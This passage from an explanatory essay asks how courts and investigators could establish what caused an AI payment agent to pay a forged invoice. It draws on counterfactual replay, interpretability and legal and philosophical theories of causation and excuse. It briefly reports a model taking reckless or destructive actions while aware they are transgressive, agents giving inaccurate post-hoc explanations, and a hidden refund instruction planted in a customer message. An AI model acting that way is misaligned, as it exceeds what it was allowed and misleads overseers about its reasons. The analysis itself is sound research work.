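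Explanations of mistakes can sound insightful without being accurate. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models tried to identify a teenager's writing, then explained their reasoning after being told the correct answer. They blamed the text or the set-up in only 4 of 603 sessions. But the model that described the underlying bias most fluently was also the one whose judgments the bias affected most. If the payment agent writes that it "should have verified the new account by phone", that is sensible general advice about invoices, which any other model could have given after reading the log.

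An agent can also give several incompatible explanations for the same choice. In an experiment reported in *BELLS-O* (2026), a model chose between two stories and then explained its choice in seven separate conversations, each starting from the same point. The seven explanations did not converge. An investigator could easily repeat this test on the payment agent. If the answers differed, the investigator would have good reason to disregard them all, but agreement might only mean that one explanation is the most obvious guess.

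Training may make agents' explanations more accurate. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) provides evidence that models trained to explain themselves can keep track of later changes in their own behaviour, even when the explanations used for training stay the same. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the overall evidence for such self-knowledge as mixed. For now, an explanation that an ordinary agent gives after an accident is best used to suggest what to test.

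### Comparison with people

People also give wrong reasons for what they do. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position when explaining their choice. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses such results alongside Turpin and colleagues' experiments, in which models favoured the first option after seeing examples where it was always correct, then gave other reasons for their answers.

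In psychology, a confabulation is a false explanation that the speaker sincerely believes. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) notes that some patients with brain lesions confabulate confidently without lying. The comparison with AI holds best for explanations an agent gives after it has acted. In both cases, a fluent, plausible explanation is poor evidence of the actual cause, even when it sounds sincere.

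The comparison is weaker for reasoning traces. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers explained a choice they had already made, whereas a model writes its trace first, and the trace becomes part of the input for its next step. The trace can therefore help cause the action, as some of Zaman and Srivastava's tests show. Investigators can also restore a model to the moment before the decision, change one sentence and run it again, or ask it the same question a hundred times without it remembering the previous answers. They cannot do this with a shopper, although a human witness may remember things that nobody wrote down.

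### Looking inside the model

Evidence from a model's activations does not rely on the model's own account of its reasoning. The most convincing evidence of this kind comes from changing something inside the model and observing the result. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an example from Anthropic. Researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found an internal feature for "Texas" that became active before the answer "Austin". When they replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had not been using the "Texas" feature to reach its answer, the answer would probably not have changed in that way. But this kind of analysis takes a lot of human effort for each prompt.

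Natural language autoencoders require fewer resources. One copy of a model turns an activation into a few English phrases, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from those phrases. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction. In one case, Claude ignored the output of a rigged tool and repeated its earlier answer. According to the descriptions, it was reusing a stored answer, and a separate method confirmed this. An investigator in the payment case would want this kind of finding.

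Šekrst and Geld object that a successful reconstruction shows only that a description identifies the activation, not that the description is true. A passport number likewise identifies a person without describing them. For the payment agent, the phrase "believes the invoice is genuine" might simply accompany activations typical of routine invoices. Šekrst and Geld warn that a regulator might treat such a phrase as testimony, or its absence as exoneration.

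Developers already examine models' internals to draw conclusions about particular kinds of behaviour. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that the company's analyses indicate the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. The opposing side in a lawsuit would want to know whether a second team of experts would reach the same conclusion.

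Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested how far such conclusions depend on the analyst's choices. The study looked at circuits, the parts of a network that an analysis identifies as producing a particular behaviour. It used GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Mahale varied seven choices an analyst has to make, including how to disable a component and how to measure the effect, and took every option from published work. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit, and a program turned each circuit into the kind of statement a developer might file under the EU's AI Act.

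The two statements differed for 73.2 per cent of pairs of combinations. The most common statement, at 41.1 per cent of the total, was that the behaviour came mainly from the model's early layers. The next, at 28.5 per cent, was that it came from the late layers. Two analysts who each picked a combination at random would reach the same statement about 27 per cent of the time: about 17 per cent for the first statement (0.411 × 0.411), 8 per cent for the second, and 2 per cent for the seven others combined.

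Agreeing on part of the method still leaves much disagreement. When all analysts used the same measure of effect, the most influential of the seven choices, 59.4 per cent of pairs still differed. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, and only the part of the model to which they attributed the behaviour, 27.1 per cent differed. The circuits did contain real information, since they were more stable than random ones of the same size. The study covers one small model and one task, so the rate for a modern agent could be higher or lower.

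Agreement between experts would not be enough either. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, cites the 73.2 per cent figure and adds that evidence could be perfectly stable and still track the wrong thing. An expert who relies on the agent's internals should therefore show that the conclusion holds under other reasonable settings, and that changing the supposed cause changes the agent's action.

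### What the line about the bank details proves

The line in the payment case is weak evidence of why the agent paid, because it gives a reason not to pay. Something else must have led to the payment. The model may have recorded the mismatch routinely, without it affecting the decision, or an assurance in the email that the supplier had changed banks may have outweighed it.

*From Evidence to Action* (2026), which tested ten combinations of models and agent software, gives some support to the second possibility. It found that agents may carry on even when the researchers withhold decisive evidence, and that they respond more to a conflicting claim from the person making a request than to missing evidence alone. But the study measured what evidence the agents had, not what they relied on internally. An investigator would have to remove the assurance from the email and replay the run to find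 out whether it caused this payment.

The line is much better evidence that a warning was available. Before the money left, the trace contained a statement that the account number did not match the one on file. Anyone can confirm this by comparing the invoice with the supplier's record. An employee reviewing the payment could have read the statement, and a simple program could have searched for such statements and held the payment. This holds even if an expert proves that the line had no influence on the agent.

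The company could still argue that the warning was of little practical use. If the agent paid within a second of writing the line, nobody could have acted on it without an approval step, although the company itself had switched that step off. If the model's host kept the full trace and passed on a summary without the line, only the host had access to the warning. A reviewer would also have had less reason to stop this invoice if the agent had written the same thing about hundreds of harmless ones. Investigators can check each of these points from timestamps, access records and earlier logs, without determining what went on inside the model.

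An explanation the agent gives the morning after the payment cannot serve as a warning, even if it is accurate, because nobody could have read it beforehand. The same is true of a later analysis of the model's activations, unless somebody was already monitoring them when the agent paid.

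## Finding which step caused the harm

Lawyers usually begin looking for a cause by asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct, which is called the but-for test. In *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), an employment discrimination case, the U.S. Supreme Court described this test as changing one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes.

Many events have several but-for causes. The court's example is a collision in which one driver ran a red light and the other failed to signal a turn. If either had followed the rules, the cars would not have collided, so both drivers caused the accident. Under a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, a but-for cause need not be the sole cause or even a primary one.

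### When each of two causes is enough

The but-for test gives strange results when two causes would each have been enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes two fires that merge and burn down a house. Neither fire passes the test, because the other would have destroyed the house without it, yet courts hold liable anyone who culpably started either one. In a variant, one fire destroys the house shortly before the other arrives. Again neither passes, although the first fire clearly did the damage.

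Legal scholars have proposed several ways to fix this problem. Under the NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set"), an act is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the harm. Both of the merging fires count as causes under this test. In the variant, only the first fire does, because the house has already burned down when the second arrives.

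Another way to repair the but-for test is to hold some of the actual facts fixed while changing the supposed cause. If an investigator removes the first fire but holds fixed the fact that the second fire reached only ashes, the house survives. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) treats the but-for test as the special case in which nothing else is held fixed.

Many American courts ask instead whether the conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. Weigand (2019) argues in *Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation* that courts overuse this test and risk finding causation where the conduct was neither necessary nor sufficient for the harm.

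The payment case could raise the same difficulty. Suppose the company had hired an outside bookkeeper to approve payments, and the bookkeeper habitually approved everything unread. Switching approval back on would not have prevented the loss, because the bookkeeper would have approved the invoice anyway. A more careful bookkeeper would not have prevented it either, because with approval off the invoice would never have reached them. Neither failure therefore passes the but-for test. Courts are less willing to modify the test here than in the case of the fires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they mostly impose no liability when several people each failed to prevent a harm, or each disabled a protection against it, and any one of these failures would have been enough for the harm to occur. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* (Lando and Schweizer, 2021)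 analyses how causation rules affect incentives. If each party can escape liability by pointing to the other's carelessness, neither has much reason to be careful.

### Turning the test into an experiment

Courts normally have to guess what would have happened if someone had acted differently. In one American case, a crewman fell off a tug that had no life preserver and drowned. The court had to decide whether the missing life preserver caused his death. Because nobody could repeat the accident, it had to guess whether anyone would have thrown one in time and whether he would have reached it.

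An investigator can repeat an AI agent's run if the log and the model are still available. In a counterfactual replay, the investigator restores the agent to an earlier point, changes one thing and lets it continue. The following invented counts show what 100 replays under each condition might produce in the payment case.

| Change | Replays that ended in payment |
|---|---|
| None | 62 of 100 |
| Forged email removed | 1 of 100 |
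| Human approval switched on | 4 of 100 |

The first row is below 100 because the model makes new random choices in each replay. Even with the forged email and no human approval, the agent does something other than pay in 38 replays.

The second and third rows can answer the legal question. With approval on, 4 of 100 replays still end in payment. So of the 62 payments made under the original conditions, at most about 4 would have gone through anyway, and approval would have stopped at least 58:

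(62 − 4) / 62 = 94%

The same calculation for the forged email gives (62 − 1) / 62 = 98%. Civil courts require only a probability above 50%, so both the email and the disabled approval easily pass the but-for test.

We can't choose between them from the log. The counts are too small to show even that the email was the slightly bigger cause. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026), an open-source tool for this kind of experiment, attaches a confidence interval to every rate. Its formula gives 95 per cent intervals of about 0.2 to 5.4 per cent without the email and 1.6 to 9.8 per cent with approval on, and these overlap. Thousands more replays might show that removing the email prevents a few more payments than approval does, but that has little to do with whether the fraudster or the manager behaved worse.

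### What to put in place of the cause

Someone also has to decide what replaces whatever is removed. The investigator could delete the forged email, replace it with a genuine invoice showing the old account number, or keep it and remove only the assurance that the supplier had changed banks. These three experiments could give different counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies this as a general weakness of the but-for test, which requires a court to imagine the world without the defendant's act but doesn't specify what should replace that act.

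*Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, describes methods that delete, replace or neutralise an event and then rerun what follows. Mahale avoids deletion because an agent with a missing step may face a situation it would not normally meet.

Human approval is especially hard to replay because the experiment needs a human. The 4 in the table is based on the assumption that the reviewer nearly always notices the wrong account number. A reviewer who approved invoices within seconds might let almost all 62 through. Replaying the agent does not solve this problem, which is the same one as in the life preserver example. Records of how the company's staff handled earlier approvals would be better evidence than an expert's assumption about a typical reviewer.

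### Why reading the log is not enough

A cheaper approach would be to have an expert or another AI model read the log and name the step that caused the failure. Researchers have tested AI models on this task using Who&When, a collection of failed agent runs with the decisive step labelled. In *DeFA* (2026), a comparison method that judges the log step by step named the exact step in 22 to 27 per cent of cases and came within three steps in about 60 per cent. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) found the task difficult for every model family it tested, and larger models were not consistently better.

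Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a reader of a finished log can't, even in principle, distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely accompanied it. They cite a study of failed runs in which a common fault, inadequate checking, was also frequent in successful runs. In the payment case, the obvious candidate for the cause is the line where the agent noted the mismatch and carried on. If that line appears just as often in the 38 replays without a payment, it explains very little.

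Researchers can create failures with a known cause. *ReCast* (2026) describes a successor to Who&When whose makers inserted one error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. This produced 12,326 failures, each with an error that passes the but-for test. Real accidents may not have a single cause of this kind.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, worked with mistakes that agents made on their own in the simulated back office of an online shop. An AI model read each failed run, picked a step and proposed one different action. The researchers restored the agent to that step, substituted the new action and let the agent continue five times. They also did this with the agent's original action, as a placebo:

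causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

In the placebo test, the researchers picked steps at random and changed nothing, and the agent still succeeded 27.7 per cent of the time because it had another try. Without the placebo, an expert could have presented these recoveries as proof of a cause. Grok 4.7 scored highest of the 13 models, with a causal repair of 51.3 percentage points across 62 failures, but no difference between models was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

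Some of these failures had more than one but-for cause. In one run, an agent handling compensation for late deliveries sent the customer an inadequate email at step 43. Nine models rewrote the email, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of five tries, up from one. Two others made the agent look up an order at step 34, and it then succeeded in three of five tries, up from none. In 5 of the 62 failures, no model could repair the run with a single action. Canale and Soulis point out that some failures combine several independent mistakes, so correcting any one of them is not enough. A but-for test that changes one step at a time would find no cause in such a run.

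An expert also has to show that the replay starts from the same state as the original run, because hidden differences can change what happens next. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each state several times. The restored copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original continuation in 9 of the 24 states when tool failures were rare and in 20 when failures were more common. The saved states had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers restored that too, every copy matched the original. A court should therefore ask whether an unaltered replay matches what happened in the original run, not only whether replays match each other. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no report of such a check for any of the earlier replay methods they reviewed.

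### Three measures of a step's effect

Changing an early step can change every later one, so an investigator has to decide how to handle the later steps in a replay. Mahale's *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, from September 2026, defines three measures that handle them differently. In each, the agent chooses again at one step, and the investigator compares the average outcome with the original one.

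- **Marginal total effect:** later steps respond to the new choice and make fresh random choices of their own.
- **Total effect under the same random draws:** later steps respond to the new choice but reuse the random numbers from the original run.
- **Direct effect:** later steps repeat their original actions, whatever the new choice was.

Writing y for the original outcome, Y for the outcome of a replay and E for the average over many replays, the measures for step k are:

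marginal total effect = E[Y, with k redone and fresh draws afterwards] − y

same-draws total effect = E[Y, with k redone and the original draws afterwards] − y

direct effect = E[Y, with k redone and the original actions afterwards] − y

Subtracting the direct effect from the same-draws total effect gives the mediated effect, which is the part that works by changing later steps.

Mahale applies these measures to an artificial chain of four steps, each of which produces a 0 or a 1. Steps 0 and 2 are coin tosses that affect nothing. Step 1 stands for a retrieval, such as fetching a document, and is also a coin toss. Step 3 stands for a tool call that acts on what the agent retrieved. It copies the value from step 1 with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise does the opposite. The outcome depends on both:

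outcome = w × retrieval + (1 − w) × tool call, with w = 0.5

In the original run, the four steps produced 0, 1, 1 and 1. The random draw at step 3 was 0.770, which is below 0.9, so the tool call copied the retrieval. The outcome was 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.

| Measure | Step 0 (affects nothing) | Step 1 (decisive retrieval) | Step 2 (affects nothing) | Step 3 (tool call) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal total effect | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
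| Same-draws total effect | 0 | −0.50 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Direct effect | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Mediated effect | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The retrieval column shows how the measures work. A new coin toss is equally likely to give 0 or 1. With the original draw of 0.770, the tool call copies either value, so the outcome is 0 or 1 and averages 0.5, which is 0.5 below the original. If the tool call stays at 1, the outcome is 0.5 or 1 and averages 0.75, so the direct effect is −0.25. The remaining −0.25 comes from the change in the tool call.

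### Why a step that did nothing can look decisive

Step 0 has no influence on the outcome, yet its marginal total effect equals that of the retrieval. Redoing step 0 and redrawing the later steps also repeats the coin toss for the retrieval, so the measure includes the retrieval's effect. Step 2's measure includes the effect of the tool call in the same way. With the retrieval still at 1, the new tool call is 1 nine times in ten, and the average outcome is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. Mahale proves that these ties occur on every run of the chain, so more replays would not break them.

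An expert could easily make this mistake in the payment case. Suppose the agent began by checking today's date, which had no bearing on its decision. If the investigator restarts the run at that step, the agent also decides again whether to pay, and in 38 of 100 replays it doesn't. Because the agent did pay in the original run, redoing the date check appears to lower the chance of payment by 38 percentage points.

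Reusing the original random draws removes this illusion, and both idle steps score exactly zero. This requires the log to record the randomness behind each choice in a form the investigator can match to the right step. According to Mahale, recording it adds no overhead if the designers plan for it, but they can't add it afterwards.

### Why a zero does not clear a step

Under the same random draws, every step that did nothing scores zero, but so do some steps that influenced the outcome. In about one run in ten, the draw at step 3 is 0.9 or higher, and the tool call does the opposite of the retrieval. The outcome is then 0.5 whether the retrieval is 1 and the tool call is 0, or the reverse. Redoing the retrieval therefore never changes the outcome, and its total effect is zero. Its direct effect on these runs is still 0.25 in size, but its effect through the tool call cancels this out.

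The cancellation is exact only because both influences have equal weight. Mahale tried five other values of w and found no exact zeros, but kept w = 0.5 because it was the worst case for the method. Opposing influences are plausible in a real agent. Mahale's example is a retrieved document that supports approving something and also leads a later checking step to raise a flag. The forged invoice in the payment case is similar, since it gave the agent a reason to pay and also contained the wrong account number.

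A zero can also mean that replaying the step never changed it. If the tool call always copied the retrieval, replaying it would produce the same action every time, and all three measures would be zero however important the tool call was. An expert who reports a zero should therefore also report how often the replayed step came out differently.

The direct effect has its own weakness, because it can depend on a sequence of events that would rarely happen. When the new retrieval is 0, the investigator has to hold the tool call at 1, which the agent would then choose only one time in ten.

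Mahale tested the measures on a constructed chain that used coin tosses in place of a language model, so the results are about the measures themselves, not a deployed system. Mahale also designed an experiment to test whether ordinary logs identify the real causes of decisions in a live system, but had no access to a suitable system and published the plan without running it.

### The retrieval or the tool call

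Shah had already noticed that early, irrelevant steps can show an effect when every later choice is random, and therefore proposed selecting the latest step whose effect is still statistically distinguishable from zero. Shah calls this step the point of commitment because it is the last point at which deciding again could still rescue the run.

Mahale compared Shah's rule with choosing the step that has the largest same-draws total effect, using 60 random runs of the four-step chain. Shah's rule selected the tool call in all 60 runs. The other method selected the retrieval in 52 runs and agreed with Shah's rule in the other 8.

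Mahale does not conclude that either is wrong. Shah's rule identifies the step at which the outcome became inevitable, which was the tool call. The largest same-draws effect identifies the step whose own action made the most difference, usually the retrieval. Anyone who submits such an analysis as evidence should therefore state which of these steps it identifies.

Small details can change which step the rule selects. In Shah's example, a customer-support agent reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. It finds the order, decides on a refund, issues it and sends a polite reply. Shah says it would be a mistake to blame the step that issued the refund, because it followed mechanically from the decision before it. The rule gives the same answer, since redoing a mechanical step changes nothing. In Mahale's chain, however, the tool call departs from the retrieval one time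 in ten, which is enough for the rule to select the tool call. If the tool call always copied the retrieval, the rule would select the retrieval instead. In the payment case, the developer and the company could therefore argue about a step because the agent's behavior there occasionally varies.

### Splitting the effect between causes

An investigator could give each cause a share instead of choosing one, but adding up the separate effects doesn't work when causes depend on each other. In the payment case, removing the email lowers the payment rate by 61 percentage points and switching on approval lowers it by 58. These effects add up to 119 points, although there were only 62 to explain.

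Shah uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages each factor's effect over every order in which the factors could be added. Suppose another 100 replays, with the email removed and approval on, produce no payments (this count is also invented). The email then adds 4 points when approval is on and 61 when it is off. Disabling approval adds 1 point without the email and 58 with it.

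email: (4 + 61) / 2 = 32.5 points

disabled approval: (1 + 58) / 2 = 29.5 points

The shares now add up to 62. Shah tested the method on an artificial case in which two steps had to go wrong together. The method gave those two steps 0.44 and 0.45, and almost nothing to a third step that played no part.

The result for the payment case assigns roughly half the effect to a criminal and half to a manager who changed a setting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, courts that divide liability may consider the strength of each causal connection, but they also consider degrees of fault, which replays don't measure. In *When Machines Break the Law*, Morales proposes that auditors run simulations on recorded logs and that courts use the resulting scores to divide liability. Whoever wrote the scoring formula would then be making a legal judgment in advance for every case.

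### Choosing among causes

Methods differ in which steps they count when several pass the but-for test. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, Who&When defines the decisive step as the earliest one that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) likewise instructs its AI judge to prefer the earliest of several similar candidates, whereas Shah's rule picks the latest. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts every step for which at least one replacement would have made the run succeed.

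Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. They accept either step as an answer, because an operator mainly wants to know whether a correction works. An engineer who wants to prevent similar mistakes might prefer step 5, while someone designing a last-minute check would be more interested in step 40, even though the replays are the same for both.

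These methods also consider only what happened during the run. The manager in the payment case switched off approval before the run began, so an investigator who tested each of the agent's steps would never test that decision. The developer's choices came even earlier, though Shah's tool can replace the model partway through a run. If other models rarely paid the forged invoice, the developer's model would also be a but-for cause. Someone has to decide which of these possibilities to test, and ordinary intuitions may not be a neutral guide. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, participants preferred to assign causality to a human over an AI even when both had done the same thing.

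Mahale knew every probability in the four-step chain, but the two rules still selected different steps. More data could not have made them agree, because they addressed different questions. The law sometimes treats causation as a matter of degree, and a sufficiently good experiment might measure that degree, but choosing the question is a normative decision, meaning one about what ought to matter.

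The law makes part of this decision through a second requirement, proximate cause, which excludes some but-for causes as too remote or coincidental. Legal theorists disagree about whether this is a question of fact or of policy. Under one of its rules, another person's later wrongdoing, if voluntary and intentional, can break the chain between an earlier act and the harm. The fraudster sent the email after the manager had switched off approval, so the company could argue that the fraud broke the chain. A client who lost money would reply that approval existed to stop payments like this one. The replays would produce the same counts whichever argument the court accepted.

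## Whether explaining an act excuses it

Hardly anyone would blame a driver who faints without warning and causes a crash. The medical explanation excuses the driver because it shows a specific fact, that the driver was unconscious. Some philosophers and neuroscientists have argued much more broadly that a sufficiently detailed explanation of any act undermines blame for it. If they are right, a complete log might excuse everyone involved in the payment case, or at least make people feel that it does.

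### Justification, excuse and mitigation

In *A Plea for Excuses*, Austin (1956) distinguishes two ways of answering an accusation. Someone who justifies an act accepts responsibility but denies that it was wrong, while someone who excuses it admits that it was bad but denies full responsibility. A person who dropped a tea tray could justify it by saying that an emotional storm was about to break out, or excuse it by saying that there was a wasp.

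The manager who switched off human approval could offer a justification or an excuse. "Suppliers were about to stop deliveries because we kept paying late" is a justification, and it succeeds if the risk was worth taking. "The developer told me the agent would hold any payment to a new account" is an excuse. Both give reasons, and *The Mark of Responsibility*, by the legal philosopher John Gardner, treats justification and excuse as two kinds of rational explanation, one direct and the other indirect. A list of computations or brain events is a different kind of explanation because it could be complete without mentioning anyone's reasons.

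Few excuses remove all blame. Austin observes that someone who has broken a dish may have no better defence than clumsiness, which is itself a criticism. If the manager says "I meant to switch approval back on and forgot", the charge becomes carelessness instead of recklessness. Lawyers use the term "mitigation" for a ground for less blame or a lighter penalty, and it can be hard to classify as excuse or justification. A person who pleads provocation may mean that they had partly lost control, which is a partial excuse, or that the victim deserved it, which is a partial justification.

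Hart, in *Legal Responsibility and Excuses*, lists mistake, accident, provocation, duress and insanity as the headings under which criminal lawyers consider excuses. Here is how the main ones might apply to the manager.

| Ground | Why it can excuse | What the manager might say |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance or mistake | The person did not know the fact that made the act wrong | "The manual said the agent would hold payments to new accounts" |
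| Duress | A threat left the person with a choice that few people could resist | "A gang threatened my family unless I switched approval off" |
| Incapacity | The person could not understand or control what they were doing | "I was delirious with fever when I changed the setting" |

Weaker versions of the same pleas may reduce blame without excusing the act. Morse (2011) writes in *Neuroscience and the Future of Personhood and Responsibility* that the law may excuse someone who gives in to a threat that most citizens would find supremely difficult to resist. A director's threat to dismiss the manager would fall well short of that, but it might reduce the manager's blame.

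No legal system accepts every excuse. Some minor offences, such as Hart's example of selling adulterated milk, carry strict liability, so even a careful person's ignorance is no defence. Problems of proof also limit excuses. It is fairly easy to show that someone had no control over their muscles, harder to show that they didn't know a gun was loaded, and harder still to show that passion had overcome their self-control. Courts depend more on the person's own account in the later cases, so they are more cautious about defects of the will than about gaps in knowledge. Some legal systems avoid this problem by assuming that the defendant knew whatever a "reasonable man" would have known. Negligence law uses a similar standard, so an excuse that spares the manager blame may still leave the company liable to a client who lost money.

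Hart defended excuses on grounds of fairness. Many offences, such as breaking a state monopoly on road transport, involve no obvious moral wrong, so excuses can't exist only to protect people who are morally innocent. Pomona College's *Philosophy 34*, a set of course notes, explains that Hart also rejected deterrence as the basis for excuses, because punishing an innocent person might sometimes be useful. He thought people should have the opportunity to avoid punishment through their own choices. He compared excuses to the rules that invalidate contracts, wills and marriages made by mistake or under threat. According to Nayfeld's *Criminal Responsibility*, the resulting rule is that the state may punish only people who broke the law, had certain capacities and had a fair opportunity to obey. People can meet these conditions even if everything they do has a cause.

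### Excuses about the act and about the person

If someone steps on your hand while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if they had done it out of contempt, but you will resent it much less. In *Freedom and Resentment*, Strawson (1962) uses this example to argue that resentment is a reaction to the attitude towards you that another person's conduct reveals.

Excuses can work in two ways. Some, such as "he didn't know" and "he was pushed", are about the injury. They show that it did not express ill will or indifference, but others can still expect consideration from the person, as they would from any ordinary adult. Others, such as "he's only a child" and "he was acting under post-hypnotic suggestion", are about the person. People who accept the second kind tend to adopt what Strawson calls the objective attitude. They think about how to manage, treat or train the person, and they can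 "at most pretend to quarrel" with him. Engineers normally take this attitude to software from the start. After a bad payment, they change the agent's settings, retrain the model or replace it.

Strawson then asks whether a belief in determinism should lead people to take the objective attitude towards everyone. Determinism is roughly the thesis that past events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, including every human decision. It doesn't imply that nobody knows what they are doing, so it can't excuse everyone on the grounds of ignorance. Nor can it imply that everyone is psychologically abnormal, since abnormality can't be universal.

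People can take the objective attitude towards a normal adult for a while, out of curiosity or to escape the strains of a relationship, but Strawson thinks they could not keep it up towards everyone. They take it towards someone with severe delusions because that person cannot take part in ordinary relationships, not because they have concluded that causes determine that person's behaviour but nobody else's.

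### Greene and Cohen's argument

In *For the law, neuroscience changes nothing and everything*, Greene and Cohen (2004) expect brain science to bring the objective attitude into criminal justice. They contrast retributivists, who think offenders deserve punishment for what they did, with consequentialists, who justify punishment by its good effects, such as deterring crime. Only the retributivist view requires offenders to have acted freely.

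They argue that neuroscience doesn't change legal doctrine, because the law requires only a general capacity for rational choice. The M'Naghten test for insanity, for example, requires a "defect of reason". *Free will beyond confusion* describes a similar rule in German law, under which anyone over 14 is criminally responsible unless, for example, an illness impairs their insight or control. Brain evidence may help show that a defendant lacked the capacity for rational choice, but showing that neurons produced the crime is not enough, because neurons produce rational behaviour too.

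However, the law also depends on people's sense of justice, and Greene and Cohen think that most people care about something deeper than rationality. They want to know whether it was really him, or his genes, his upbringing or his brain. As an illustration, Greene and Cohen invent Mr Puppet. A scientist chose every gene in his body and scripted every significant event in his life so that he would become a criminal, and he duly commits a murder during a drug deal. The scientist's method works on 95 per cent of the people it is used to design. The argument then runs as follows:

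1. Mr Puppet is as rational as other murderers, so the law holds him fully responsible.
2. This seems unfair, because forces beyond his control played a dominant part in making him a murderer.
3. It makes no difference that a scientist directed those forces. They would have been just as far beyond his control if nobody had planned them.
4. Forces beyond their control also produce everyone else's actions.
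5. Nobody is therefore any freer than Mr Puppet, and nobody deserves punishment for its own sake.

If random subatomic events settle whether you order soup or salad, that makes your order random but no closer to being free.

Philosophers have long made such arguments without persuading many jurors. Greene and Cohen expect neuroscience to be more convincing because it can show the mechanism. Every influence on a person's behaviour, from their genes to their grandmother's advice, has to act through the brain. They imagine a film of your brain as you choose between soup and salad, with the neurons that favour soup marked in red and those that favour salad in blue. In slow motion, you can see the moment when the blue neurons outweigh the red ones and you ask for the salad. They predict that jurors who grew up with such films will see no point in asking whether a defendant could have done otherwise.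 Courts would still punish people for practical reasons and excuse young children and the insane, whom the law cannot deter.

Nobody has made a film of a human brain reaching a decision, with the neurons favouring each option marked in red or blue. An AI agent's log and activations together come much closer to such a film, although it might be difficult to decide which parts to mark in which colour. Analysts of even the small GPT-2 model often reached different conclusions about which of its parts produced a behaviour.

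### Why a cause is not an excuse

Morse thinks this line of thought rests on the mistaken belief that causation in itself excuses, which he calls the "fundamental psycholegal error" in a passage that Greene and Cohen quote. Every act has causes, so if causes excused, nobody would be responsible for anything. Courts excuse a small child but convict a healthy adult because of a specific condition, such as the child's lack of rational capacity. A cause matters only if it produces such a condition. In the example from Pomona College's notes on Morse, you may have an excuse if someone held a gun to your head, but not because your behaviour has causes going back to the big bang.

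Morse invents a driver called Collera who is stuck behind a slow vehicle, announces that he is going to kill the other driver, and rams the vehicle at high speed. Tests later find brain activity associated with poor self-control, a history of severe childhood abuse, and a genetic profile linked to antisocial behaviour in people who suffered such abuse. These findings may help explain the killing, but none of them gives Collera a specific defence to murder. An expert witness would have to show how the findings bear on whether he acted intentionally or met the criteria for an excuse. *Criminal Responsibility and Neuroscience* likewise holds that the origin of an intention doesn't matter, provided that the person intended the act and understood its likely consequences.

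Morse takes a different challenge more seriously, the claim that people's beliefs and intentions have no effect on what they do. If that were true, people would not be agents, and holding them responsible would make no sense. But Morse considers the evidence for this claim far too weak, and calls proposals to overhaul legal practice because of it "neuroarrogance".

Greene and Cohen agree with Morse about what the law currently requires, but they regard the supposed error as a sign of what people really care about. Kolber (2013), in *The Neurolaw Revolution*, finds neither position persuasively defended. One of Kolber's objections, reported in *Unable or Unwilling to Exercise Self-control?*, is to their shared view of current law. No statute or case explicitly holds people responsible for rational but unfree choices, and the original lawmakers may have assumed that self-control was a free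 choice. Greene and Cohen acknowledge that their prediction about future jurors may be wrong. Experiments on punishment can test part of it by showing people the mechanism behind a crime.

### Whether reasons were bypassed

Fileva and Tresan (2015), in *Will Retributivism Die and Will Neuroscience Kill It?*, also hope that retributive punishment will disappear, but they expect growing compassion to end it. They accept that the scientist's interference would at least mitigate Mr Puppet's guilt. They mainly object to extending this conclusion to everyone else, because in most ordinary cases the causes of an act do not seriously reduce a person's ability to choose. The brain images that defence lawyers show in court always contain an abnormality, such as damage or a cyst, rather than a normal brain working normally.

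The film of the brain does not persuade the two philosophers either. They suggest that the salad neurons may win because you choose the salad. One of them discussed the film with about 40 students, and none seemed to think it would convince them that their choice was determined. This was only a classroom discussion, but it is slight evidence against Greene and Cohen's prediction.

Fileva and Tresan then change the story so that, as you reach for the last bowl of soup, another customer returns and explains that he has already paid for it, and you withdraw your hand. Your brain may well start this movement before you are aware of any decision. They argue that you still act freely, because you are responding to the fact that the soup belongs to someone else. If you take it anyway, you are normally responsible for stealing it. You have an excuse if someone misled you into thinking that the soup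 belonged to nobody, or if severe amnesia prevents you from remembering what the customer said.

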